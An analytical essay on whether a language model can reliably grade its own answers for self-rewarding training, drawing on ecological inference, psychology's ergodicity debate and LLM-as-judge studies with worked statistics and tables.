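Two answers from one model will usually be closer in quality than answers from two different models. Suppose the quality scores of each model's answers to a prompt have a variance of 1. Two independent answers from the same model then have an average squared difference of 2. If they come from models whose average scores are two points apart, the figure is 2 + 2² = 6. The better answer is therefore harder to identify when one model wrote both, because there is no gap between model averages to separate them.

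Self-rewarding training recovers part of this loss by keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If the true quality of four answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same judge ranks a random pair correctly about 65% of the time and its highest- and lowest-scoring answers correctly about 76% of the time. Averaging several scores for each answer also helps, but it only reduces noise that varies from one attempt to the next. It won't correct an error the model makes every time, such as marking as correct the claim that the sky reflects the sea.

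### When group figures support a conclusion

Robinson concluded that correlations across areas cannot stand in for correlations across individuals. Later statisticians have instead tried to work out when group figures can support conclusions about individuals. *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) describes Goodman's 1953 approach with an example of two voting precincts. In one, 30% of voters are Black and 60% of the vote goes to the Democrat. In the other, 45% are Black and 51% of the vote goes to the Democrat. Because the ballot is secret, nobody knows how Black and non-Black voters each voted.

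Goodman's constancy assumption is that voters of the same race vote alike in both precincts, apart from random variation. The two precincts then give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them shows that 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters chose the Democrat. But we can't tell from the figures alone whether this assumption is right, because they fit just as well if everyone within a precinct votes alike regardless of race. In that case, the Democrat's support is 60% among both groups in one precinct and 51% among both in the other.

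*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives a more general sufficient condition for inferring how groups vote from area-level data. The condition is that, on average, how a group votes does not depend on how large the group is in the area or on the area's total population. This clearly failed in North Carolina in 1968, where the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with more Black residents, although only 0.3% of Black voters in a survey of the former Confederate states reported choosing him. White voters were more likely to support him where more of their neighbours were Black.

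Researchers can weaken the condition by comparing only areas that are alike in other respects, such as income. When Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several such methods on real elections where the true answer was available, all tended to overstate how differently racial groups vote. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, add that researchers can't tell from group figures alone whether the condition holds, because the fitting procedure makes its own errors uncorrelated with the group proportions, whether or not the true errors are. In their example, men vote more than women at each of two polling stations, at 75% against 69% in the first and 50% against 25% in the second. But the second station has a larger share of men (60% against 20%) and lower overall turnout (40% against 70%), so comparing the stations' totals suggests that men vote less.

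For self-grading, the constancy assumption can take a similar form. Suppose a model's score for its own answer equals an offset fixed for that model, plus a slope times the answer's true quality, plus noise. A line through the models' means estimates the slope within each model if every model has the same slope and the offsets are unrelated to the models' mean quality. In the table of three models that can't rank their own answers, the slope within each model is zero and each model's offset equals its mean quality, so the line through the means has a slope of 1 entirely because of the offsets.

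### Bounds without assumptions

Duncan and Davis, also in 1953, asked what can be learned from group totals without any assumptions. Cho and Manski reproduce their example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. At least 6,073 of the domestic workers must have been white, because there were too few nonwhite women to fill all the jobs. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women therefore worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women, who made up only 6.7% of the total, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

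By coincidence, 6.7% is also about the share of comparisons in the GE-consistency study that included a judge's own answer. If a judge is right on 80% of all comparisons, the 20% it gets wrong could include every comparison involving its own answer. Its accuracy on those comparisons could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If half the comparisons had involved its own answers, its errors could cover at most 40% of that half, so its accuracy there would be at least 60%.

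The same reasoning applies when models grade their own answers as pass or fail, and the numbers in Huang's three-group example carry over directly. Suppose three models write good answers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and pass 30%, 50% and 70% of their own answers. Across models, the two rates have a correlation of 1. Across individual answers, the correlation between being good and passing could be anything from −0.33 to 0.87. For example, the third model might have passed only good answers or passed every bad one.

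### Cross-model data as a prior

Political scientists need these methods because the ballot is secret, whereas developers can record every verdict a model gives on its own answers. They may still lack enough oracle labels to check those verdicts. If so, they can use data from other models as a prior, an estimate they make before testing the new model and then correct with the test results.

Suppose researchers have tested many models on pairs of their own answers. Models that write about as well as the new one ranked 72% of pairs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 6 points between models. The new model then ranks 61% of 200 labelled pairs correctly. The standard error of that result is √(0.61 × 0.39/200), or 3.4 points. With roughly normal errors, the best estimate weights each figure by one over its variance, which gives the prior a weight of 278 and the new data a weight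 of 841:

(278 × 0.72 + 841 × 0.61)/(278 + 841) ≈ 0.64

The combined estimate is 64%, with a 95% range from about 58% to 70%. The prior matters more when there are few labels. If the new model had been tested on only 20 pairs and ranked 12 correctly, the estimate would be 69%.

This calculation works only because the prior comes from models grading their own answers. If the 72% came from judging other models' answers, the prior's standard deviation of 6 points would not account for any difference between the two tasks. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, the prior's standard deviation grows to √(6² + 10²), or 11.7 points, and the estimate after 200 pairs falls to 62%. Before any test on the model's own answers, the 95% range would run from 49% to 95%, so the model might do no better than guessing. Even this wider prior is centred correctly only if models judge their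 own answers as accurately, on average, as other models' answers. If they usually do worse, for instance because their own answers are closer in quality, the prior should also be centred below 72%.

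## What psychologists learned about differences between people and changes within a person

Robinson had figures for places but wanted to know about people, and psychologists have a similar problem. They often want to know what happens inside one person from one moment to the next, but most of their studies test many people once each, so the correlations describe how people differ. Each person is the group, as each state was for Robinson, and the person's moods, answers and attempts are its members. This case is closer to self-grading than the census is, because a language model is also a single system that produces many answers.

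### Ergodicity

Peter Molenaar argued against relying on such studies in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004), using ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if measuring many people once gives the same statistics as measuring one person many times. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) sets out the two conditions for ergodicity.

The first condition is stationarity, meaning that a person's averages, variances and covariances stay the same over time. A student learning calculus breaks this condition if the work becomes less frustrating as the student improves. The second is homogeneity, meaning that everyone has the same averages, variances and covariances. Hamaker and Schuurman describe some children who try harder at school tasks when they feel in control and others who relax when they do, so no single pattern describes both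 groups.

The covariance split from the previous section shows why both conditions matter. Put people in place of models, and suppose that their momentary deviations are unrelated to their long-run means. Then at any one moment:

covariance across people = covariance of the personal means + average covariance of the deviations within people

Under homogeneity, everyone has the same means, so the first term is zero, and the average in the second term applies to each person. Stationarity makes the result hold at every other moment too.

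Molenaar thought psychological processes were very unlikely to meet these conditions and concluded that "psychometrics and statistical modeling as we now know it in psychology are incomplete". Molenaar and Campbell add in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that findings about differences between people rarely apply to individuals.

### A factor that ranks people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists often explain this with a latent variable, a quantity they don't observe directly but infer from the pattern of scores using a statistical model. General intelligence is the best-known example. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that such a variable can explain why people differ without being a process inside any of them. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom restates the conclusion that differences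 in the latent variable may cause differences in test scores, even though the variable itself has no causal effect within an individual.

The three psychologists start from the idea that a cause has to vary along with its effect. The standard measurement model gives each person one fixed position on the latent variable, so Einstein's position can't explain variation in his answers. They argue that saying Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent only compares him with some other, less intelligent person. They also trace the steps he might take to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and general intelligence isn't one of them. He reads the numbers, tries out rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13.

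Making one person taller has the same effect as swapping that person for someone taller. For example, a person in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Researchers have to study individuals to establish whether a mental ability works this way, because a model's good fit to data on many people doesn't settle the question. In simulations by Molenaar and colleagues, each simulated person had their own latent structure, yet a simple model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well.

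Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each subject. Borsboom replied that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Even if Weinberger is right, this gives premise 2 little support, because he would have shown only what must be true if a general ability is a cause, not that it is one.

Researchers now fit the same kind of statistical model to language models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) treats each model on a public leaderboard as one respondent and its benchmark results as test answers. The resulting scores may well rank models better than simple averages do. Such a general factor could also explain GE-consistency, if models that score high on it both write and judge well. But it would describe differences between models, and need not correspond to anything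 a model does when it compares two of its own answers.

### Typing, confidence and mood

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) repeats Ellen Hamaker's example about typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

| Typist | Speed on three occasions (words per minute) | Errors per 100 words | Mean speed | Mean errors |
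|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30, 40, 50 | 7, 8, 9 | 40 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 50, 60, 70 | 5, 6, 7 | 60 | 6 |
| Expert | 70, 80, 90 | 3, 4, 5 | 80 | 4 |

Across the three typists, mean speed and mean errors have a correlation of −1. Within each typist the correlation is +1.

A typist can speed up by hurrying or through years of practice. Hurrying adds errors, but practice reduces them, which is why faster typists are also more accurate. Comparing fast and slow typists is therefore a fairly good guide to how practice affects accuracy, but a bad guide to how hurrying does.

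Research on self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task, resembles self-grading more than the typing example does, because it also compares a self-assessment with actual performance. Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, studied 56 undergraduates over repeated games of Mastermind, in which players work out a hidden colour code. When a player performed well, their confidence rose, but higher confidence predicted worse performance afterwards. Across players the relation was positive, and in *Response to Bandura* Vancouver reports a correlation of 0.54 between average confidence and average performance in his Mastermind research. He suspects that players think less carefully about the clues from earlier guesses when they are confident.

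Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, also reported a negative relation for exams. They asked students, usually two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately.

Albert Bandura, who developed the theory of self-efficacy, disputed the Mastermind result with Edwin Locke in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They cited nine meta-analyses in which higher self-efficacy goes with better performance. A later meta-analysis of changes within people, *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, found an average correlation of 0.23 between confidence and performance, which fell to a non-significant 0.06 after controlling for a linear trend over time. The relation within people is therefore not generally negative, but it is also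 not generally as strongly positive as 0.54.

The explanation for the Mastermind result probably doesn't carry over to language models. A player's confidence can affect how hard they think in the next game, but a model in a self-rewarding loop scores an answer after writing it, so the score can't affect that answer's quality. That confident players sometimes do worse is therefore no particular reason to expect models to prefer their worse answers.

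Fisher and colleagues looked at how common such differences are, using six studies that had measured the same people many times. They calculated each correlation both across people on a single occasion and across occasions for a single person. In one study, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for about a month.

| Pair of ratings | Average correlation across people | Average correlation within a person | Standard deviation of the within-person correlations |
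|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Low mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Across the six studies, the two averages agreed in four of nine comparisons, all of which concerned the correlation between positive and negative emotions. In one of the four, the average correlation was −0.58 within people and −0.50 across people. So a group correlation is sometimes a good guide to the average person.

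It is a worse guide to any particular person. Fisher and colleagues stress that correlations varied two to four times as much within individuals as within groups, although these are ratios of standard deviations, not variances. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the within-person figure is the spread across different people, while the group figure is the spread across occasions with mostly the same people. The group spread was therefore bound to be small.

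With about 130 ratings per person, sampling error alone would make correlations around 0.47 vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07. The observed standard deviation was 0.23, so most of the variation reflects real differences between people. If the correlations are roughly normally distributed, 95% of people fall between 0 and 0.9. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* notes that a few people had a negative correlation between fear and avoidance, as if they were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid.

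Comparing different people can also give the opposite result from comparing the same person at different times when researchers measure brain activity during a task. Neuroscience News reported on a study of the default mode network, a set of brain regions linked to mind-wandering. People with slow reactions had more activity there than people with fast reactions, but activity went down when the same person reacted slowly.

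### What the inference needs

Adolf and Fried replied in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that Fisher and colleagues had set too strict a requirement. Results can carry over between groups and individuals even without ergodicity, provided that researchers control for whatever makes people differ or change over time. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence.

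In an example from Hamaker and Schuurman, a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but people who drink more are more anxious in general. The process isn't ergodic because people's means differ. If we subtract each person's mean, a single slope describes everyone.

Self-grading can't meet the full standard because homogeneity requires equal means. If the 15 models in the GE-consistency study had equal means, there would be no true ranking of writers or judges for the correlation to describe. An argument from cross-model correlations therefore starts from data that violate one of the two conditions.

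Conditional equivalence could still hold, but it would not be enough to support the argument. It would let researchers measure how well one model ranks its own answers and apply the result to similar models. The relation between models could still differ from the relation within each one, just as the drinkers all share the same within-person slope while the slope between them has the opposite sign.

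### A regression that separates the levels

When researchers have repeated measurements, they can estimate both relations at once. The usual method bears the name of the economist Yair Mundlak and gives each unit's mean and its deviations from that mean separate coefficients. For typist i on occasion j, with speed x and errors y:

yᵢⱼ = a + b(within) × (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ) + b(between) × x̄ᵢ + error

An ordinary regression on the nine observations in the typing table gives a slope of −0.06, which is wrong both for every typist and for the comparison between typists. The Mundlak regression gives a slope of +0.1 within typists and −0.1 between them. Typists make one more error per 100 words when they type ten words a minute faster than usual, but a typist whose average speed is ten words a minute higher than another's makes one fewer.

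A version for self-grading needs several models, and ideally several checkpoints of each, which are copies of its parameters saved at different stages of training. Every checkpoint writes several answers to each of the same prompts and scores them, and an oracle rates them too. Let s be the model's score and q the oracle's rating, for answer k to prompt p by checkpoint t of model m. A bar marks a mean over the missing subscripts:

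sₘₜₚₖ = a + b₁(qₘₜₚₖ − q̄ₘₜₚ) + b₂(q̄ₘₜₚ − q̄ₘₜ) + b₃(q̄ₘₜ − q̄ₘ) + b₄q̄ₘ + error

| Coefficient | What it compares | A positive value means that |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | Answers to one prompt by one checkpoint | the model scores its better answers higher |
| b₂ | Prompts | the model gives higher scores on prompts it answers well |
| b₃ | Checkpoints of one model | the model's scores rise as its answers improve |
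| b₄ | Models | better models give their own answers higher scores |

Self-rewarding training depends on b₁ alone, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. The regression should let b₁ vary by model and checkpoint. Otherwise, a positive average could hide a model that scores its worse answers higher, much as the average correlation between fear and avoidance hides the few people for whom it is negative.

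Item-level coupling and joint improvement concern how accurate the scores are, so they need a second regression. Let A be the share of pairs of its own answers to a prompt that a checkpoint ranks as the oracle does:

Aₘₜₚ = c + d₂(q̄ₘₜₚ − q̄ₘₜ) + d₃(q̄ₘₜ − q̄ₘ) + d₄q̄ₘ + error

Own-answer discrimination requires A to average above 50% for the model in question. Item-level coupling predicts a positive d₂, and joint improvement predicts a positive d₃. The published cross-model studies come closest to estimating d₄, but they mostly measure accuracy on other models' answers.

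Pairs of answers are harder to rank when the answers are closer in quality, so the second regression should control for the gap. Some prompts are easy for every model both to answer and to judge, which would inflate d₂ unless each prompt has its own intercept. The estimate of d₃ has the same problem as the self-efficacy meta-analysis, because if writing and judging both improve over a training run, they will correlate across its checkpoints whether or not one depends on the other. Several runs from the same starting point, trained in different ways, would separate the two skills better than a long series of checkpoints from one run.

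### Self-reports and behaviour in 11 language models

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured within-model correlations between what models said about themselves and how they behaved, rather than between grades. They asked 11 language models about their attitudes and intentions, for example whether they meant to turn over cards cautiously in a gambling game, and then had them do the task. Other tasks tested whether the models gave in to social pressure, how well their stated confidence held up, and whether they showed implicit bias. Each result is a plain correlation across about 54 runs of one model with different temperatures, random seeds and instructions. They used a Mundlak regression as one of several checks.

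The average correlation was 0.25 when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. It was 0.40 without the bias test, on which the researchers expected a negative relation. With each model's tasks combined, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to show less of a behaviour when it reported more of the matching attitude or intention. The 95% interval for Claude 4.5 Haiku runs from 0.70 to 0.79, so chance can't explain the gap between the two models.

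Moving the task to a separate conversation changed the results again. Claude 4.5 Haiku kept most of its correlation, at 0.65, but Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only two of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation. The average correlation for giving in to social pressure fell from 0.47 to about zero, apparently because the models' earlier statements had influenced what they did next.

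These results concern self-reports, not grades, so they don't show how well any of the 11 models would rank its own answers. A judge also has the answer in front of it, whereas these models had to predict behaviour. But the results show that a within-model relation can differ in sign between two models from the same company, and can depend on what else is in the conversation. A developer would therefore need to test self-grading on the model in question, with the judging prompt that training will use.

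### How models differ from people

Psychologists have a practical reason for studying differences between people rather than testing one person repeatedly. Repeated testing is slow, and people remember earlier questions, get tired and learn. To define one person's chance of answering a question correctly, theorists have had to imagine testing the person repeatedly and erasing their memory of the question each time.

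Developers can do this with a model. If the parameters stay fixed and each answer starts in a new conversation, every answer is a fresh draw from the same state, so the process is stationary by construction. A model that writes eight answers to each of 500 prompts and scores each answer three times produces 4,000 answers and 12,000 scores, compared with about 130 ratings per person in a month of surveys. Having the oracle rate the answers is the expensive part, but a smaller sample is enough for a first test. Psychologists usually have too few measurements of each person. With models, as Federiakin points out, a benchmark can include an enormous number of questions, but there are often too few models for psychometric methods.

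Developers who rely on comparisons between models are therefore using indirect evidence when direct evidence is easy to get. But a model stops being stationary at the first training update, so developers have to repeat the test as training continues.

### Model families

A second difference between people and models favours premise 2. Models from one family often differ in ways their developers know, because the developers made the changes themselves, whereas two people differ in many ways that nobody chose or recorded.

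Comparing checkpoints from a single training run most clearly measures change within a model, because the later checkpoint is the earlier one after more training, even if a leaderboard lists them as two entries. Comparing different sizes of a model is less like this, because the small one never became the large one, though they may share training data and methods. Successive releases, such as the three 70-billion-parameter Llama models in the GE-consistency study, can differ in several respects at once, including how much practice they had at judging.

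The cause of a difference may matter more than whether it is between people or within one person, and research on self-efficacy supports this. Many psychologists had concluded that self-efficacy had a positive effect between people and a negative effect or none within a person. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014) then ran an experiment that compared people with one another, and still found that self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of performance. Adolf and Fried make the related point that randomisation balances out unknown differences between people, and so allows conclusions about the effect on an average person.

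The equivalent experiment would start with many identical copies of one checkpoint, train a random half of them to write better, and test how well all of them rank their own answers. Each data point would come from a separate model, but the difference between the two halves would measure the effect of the training.

Existing comparisons within model families are weaker evidence than that, but stronger than comparisons across unrelated models. For example, Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at picking the better of two responses. This suggests that scaling up a model improves its judging and its writing together.

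But self-rewarding training differs from scaling. A larger model trained on more text can learn facts that help it both write and judge. A round of self-rewarding training makes the answers the model already prefers more probable, which doesn't require new facts from outside. In the typing example, scaling is like practice. Self-rewarding training could be like practice or like hurrying, and we can find out which only from the results of successive training rounds.

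Families are also small. A correlation of 0.9 across five sizes of one model has an approximate 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

Family comparisons therefore restore some support for premise 2. They give some reason to think that changes which make a model more capable overall improve both its writing and its judging. They offer much less support for own-answer discrimination, because each data point is still a whole model, usually tested on answers that others wrote. The three invented models in the previous section, which were progressively better at judging other models' answers but never more than 51% accurate on their own answers, could just as well be three sizes of a single family.

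## Whether a model judges well on the questions it answers well

Researchers can test item-level coupling directly by having one model answer a set of questions and judge other answers to the same questions. They then check whether its verdicts are correct more often on the questions it answered correctly.

### Eleven judges and 21 tasks

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, ran this test with 11 judge models on 21 tasks of 100 questions each. Fourteen were subjects in MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. Three were sets of school mathematics problems, including GSM8K, and four concerned people's preferences between chatbot answers. The judges marked answers from three other models, mostly weaker than the judges, as correct or incorrect, so no judge marked its own answers.

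Models that answered better also judged better, although the trend was less clear on three of the preference tasks. At first, each model also seemed to judge better on the questions it had answered correctly. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge on the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly and 33 on the rest. F1 combines precision (P, the share of answers passed by the judge that are right) with recall (R, the share of right answers that the judge passes) as 2PR/(P + R).

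Much of that difference comes from the answers being judged. When the judge gets a question wrong, weaker models usually do too, so fewer of their answers to it are right. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. If 80% of the answers are right, its F1 is 0.90. If only 20% are right, its F1 drops to 0.51, even though it tells right from wrong equally well in both cases. The judges in the study were also too lenient, each passing on average 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were right.

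To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues recorded three yes/no facts for each question: whether the judge answered it correctly (G), whether the judge's verdict was correct (J), and whether the answer being judged was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which takes out the linear influence of A on both:

r(G,J given A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

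The raw correlation between answering and judging correctly can be positive even for a judge that passes 90% of answers at random. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the judge and the other model each answer 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Then r(G,A) is 0.375, and r(J,A) is 0.794 because a judge that passes nearly everything is usually right when the answer is right. The raw correlation r(G,J) is 0.298, which equals 0.375 × 0.794, so the partial correlation controlling for A is zero.

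For the paper's three featured datasets, Lin and colleagues report 33 partial correlations, one per judge and dataset. All are positive, but 25 are below 0.3 and none is above 0.5. Of the 55 values for the other datasets, nine exceed 0.3 and none exceeds 0.5. The most precise values, those for MMLU-Pro (1,400 questions), range from 0.13 to 0.29.

Most of the highest values (11 of the 17 above 0.3) come from the preference tasks, which are the least relevant because answering in them is itself a form of judging. "Answering" meant choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and "judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen well.

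### A weak correlation can hide a large difference

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer. That goes too far, partly because two yes/no variables can only reach a correlation of 1 if they are "yes" equally often. If a share a of a model's answers and a smaller share b of its verdicts are correct, the highest possible correlation is:

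√[b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b))]

If 95% of answers and 80% of verdicts are correct, the correlation between the two can be at most √(0.04/0.19), or 0.46. The model misjudges 20% of the questions but answers only 5% wrong, so it must misjudge at least 15% of the questions despite answering them correctly. A correlation of 0.3 would then be about two-thirds of the maximum. This kind of limit probably matters for the school mathematics, where the better judges answered nearly everything correctly. One judge answered every question in the hardest set correctly, which makes its correlation undefined, but the paper lists it as zero.

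The ceiling doesn't explain the low values on MMLU-Pro, where the judges made more mistakes. But even there, a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 can correspond to a large difference in accuracy, as figures from another study, *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), show. *S2J* tested 12 models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so a judge gained nothing by approving every answer. It reports how often each model solved the problems, how often it picked the right answer, and how often it picked the wrong one on a problem it had solved. The last three columns of this table follow from those figures for MMLU-Pro.

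| Model | Solves the problem | Picks the right answer when it solved the problem | Picks the right answer when it didn't | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 72% | 70% | 64% | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 66% | 57% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73% | 76% | 59% | 0.17 |
| RRM 32B | 83% | 85% | 57% | 0.27 |
| RM-R1 7B (DeepSeek version) | 60% | 79% | 50% | 0.31 |

RRM 32B has a correlation of only 0.27, against a ceiling of 0.92. Yet it picks the right answer 85% of the time on problems it can solve and 57% of the time on those it can't, where guessing would give 50%. Its ability to judge is therefore not independent of its ability to solve.

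Across the 12 models, how well a model solves questions has a correlation of 0.93 with how well it judges answers to them, while the correlations within single models range from 0.06 to 0.31. Part of this gap arises because averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the noise in single verdicts, which would make the correlation across models higher even if the underlying link were the same. But the correlation across models doesn't show that the link is five times as strong in one model as in another.

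Sun and colleagues also asked why models misjudge problems they can solve, which happened in 14% to 37% of cases on average over three benchmarks. They attribute this to models solving problems less well while judging. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B solved a problem about the graph of a function, then praised a wrong solution step by step and marked down the right one. When they trained this model with rewards both for solving the problem during judging and for reaching the correct verdict, the share of solvable problems it misjudged fell from 37% to 21%, compared with 30% when they rewarded only the verdict. How strongly solving and judging are linked therefore depends partly on how a model judges.

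### Hard problems, easy problems and better writers

The relation across models also changes with problem difficulty. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and mark answers to them. They sampled 64 answers per problem from each model and measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers. They scored judging by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

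Across all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging, and the relation was nearly linear. The relation looked different when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

| Problems | Average share of right answers | Relation between solving and judging across models |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% to 30% | Mostly flat; in mathematics, judging levels off at about 65% |
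| Medium | 40% to 50% | A straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80% to 90% | A straight line until a model solves about 90%, then much steeper |

They call hard problems threshold-limited because even the best models solve too few of them for extra skill to improve their judging. On the easiest problems the relation is saturated, meaning that solving ability no longer predicts which model is the better judge. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solve nearly all of these problems, yet their judging scores differ by about ten points.

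These comparisons are between models, but Zhou and colleagues also compared each judge's performance on harder and easier problems. As problems got easier, judges accepted more of the right answers, but their rejection of wrong answers followed no clear trend. Coupling therefore appeared only in accepting right answers, except in two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, which improved at both.

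This is probably because judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they are grading. On hard problems, GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own working for 39% of the right answers it rejected. On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a judge less accurate than guessing. If there are three options and the judge has picked a wrong one, it will reject every right answer. It will also accept any wrong answer that matches its own, which half of them will if wrong choices are random. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%.

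A judge's success also depends on which model made the mistake. On mathematics problems that every model sometimes got wrong, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic errors or never reach an answer, while a strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong result. This is another reason a model in a long self-rewarding loop needs to improve at judging as well as answering.

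### The danger of strong coupling

Lin and colleagues try to strengthen the weak correlations with a self-reference method, in which the judge first answers the question itself and then receives that answer as a reference when it marks another model's. This raised the partial correlations by about 0.35 on average and brought 22 of the 33 above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro questions that the judges had answered correctly, their scores for marking wrong answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. On questions they had answered wrongly, they judged worse than before, because they marked right answers against a wrong reference. Overall, the method helped on MMLU-Pro if the judge answered more than half the questions correctly.

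That tradeoff is reasonable when one model grades another's work, but much less attractive for self-grading, where the answer and the reference come from the same model and can contain the same mistake. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then grades all 100 answers, 80 of them correctly. The usefulness of its grades depends on which 20 answers it misgraded.

| Coupling between answers and verdicts | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Share of passed answers that are right |
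|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| None | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 94% |
| As negative as possible | 60 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% |

With perfect coupling, the judge misgrades exactly the questions the writer got wrong. It passes every answer, so its grades give no information about which answers are right, even though 80% of the grades are correct. A judge with the same accuracy but no coupling would catch most of the mistakes.

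The same problem arises when a model ranks several answers to one prompt. If it grades each answer by comparing it with a fresh answer of its own, it in effect rewards whatever answer it gives most often. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 70% of the time. Right answers then pass 30% of the time and wrong ones 70%, so training would make the mistake more common. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over seven alternatives, each would pass only 10% of the time and training would help.

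A model can judge better on questions it usually answers well without causing this damage, provided that its verdicts still beat chance on the questions it usually gets wrong. Sun and colleagues report judging accuracy between 50% and 64% on unsolved problems, so some models' verdicts on those problems offered little or nothing to learn from.

### Producing an answer and recognising one

A model can produce an answer and then reject it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give the example of ChatGPT, which answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 and then called "7+8=15" false. They measured how often models avoid such contradictions, which they called generator-validator consistency, or GV-consistency. A model that judged every answer correct would score 100% on a simple version of this measure, so they sometimes asked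 the model for a deliberately wrong answer, or had it choose between two options in random order, to make chance agreement 50%. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time and Alpaca 30B, a small open model, 60%.

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca 30B only on cases where its judgments had matched its answers. Its consistency rose above 90%, and both its answers and its judging improved without any human labels. But consistency alone doesn't make grades useful. A model that gets a sum wrong and marks the result correct is consistent, and so is the perfectly coupled model in the table above, which passes everything it writes.

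*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2023) proposed that models, unlike people, can produce expert-looking work without being able to understand it. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of these, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a suitable answer and worse at picking one from a list. The paper also plotted writing scores against picking scores with one point per task, a coarse version of item-level coupling, and found a flatter slope for GPT-4 than for people. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. When a model grades several of its own answers to one prompt, the alternatives are more like those in the second case.

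With facts, models judge better than they generate. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. This is compatible with West and colleagues' finding, because they had models choose between close alternatives, and a writing task has many acceptable answers. A fact has only one right answer, and confirming it takes less knowledge than producing it. Davidson and colleagues conclude that for facts, generation and verification are distinct capabilities that researchers should measure separately.

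When an invented fact was replaced with a new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the new and old ones as true when judging answers. Pass-or-fail grades from such a model couldn't distinguish the new answer from the old one.

They then tested larger commercial models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both with the best-documented ones, which is item-level coupling. The models recognised the facts in between but often couldn't recall them, and for these a model's own grades could teach it something. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled 50% of the final scores, accepted 80% of the true scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the false ones. If those verdicts are independent, it would rate a true score above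 a false one in 70% of pairs, do the reverse in 2% and give both the same grade in the rest. If training dropped the ties, about 97% of the remaining pairs would be ranked correctly.

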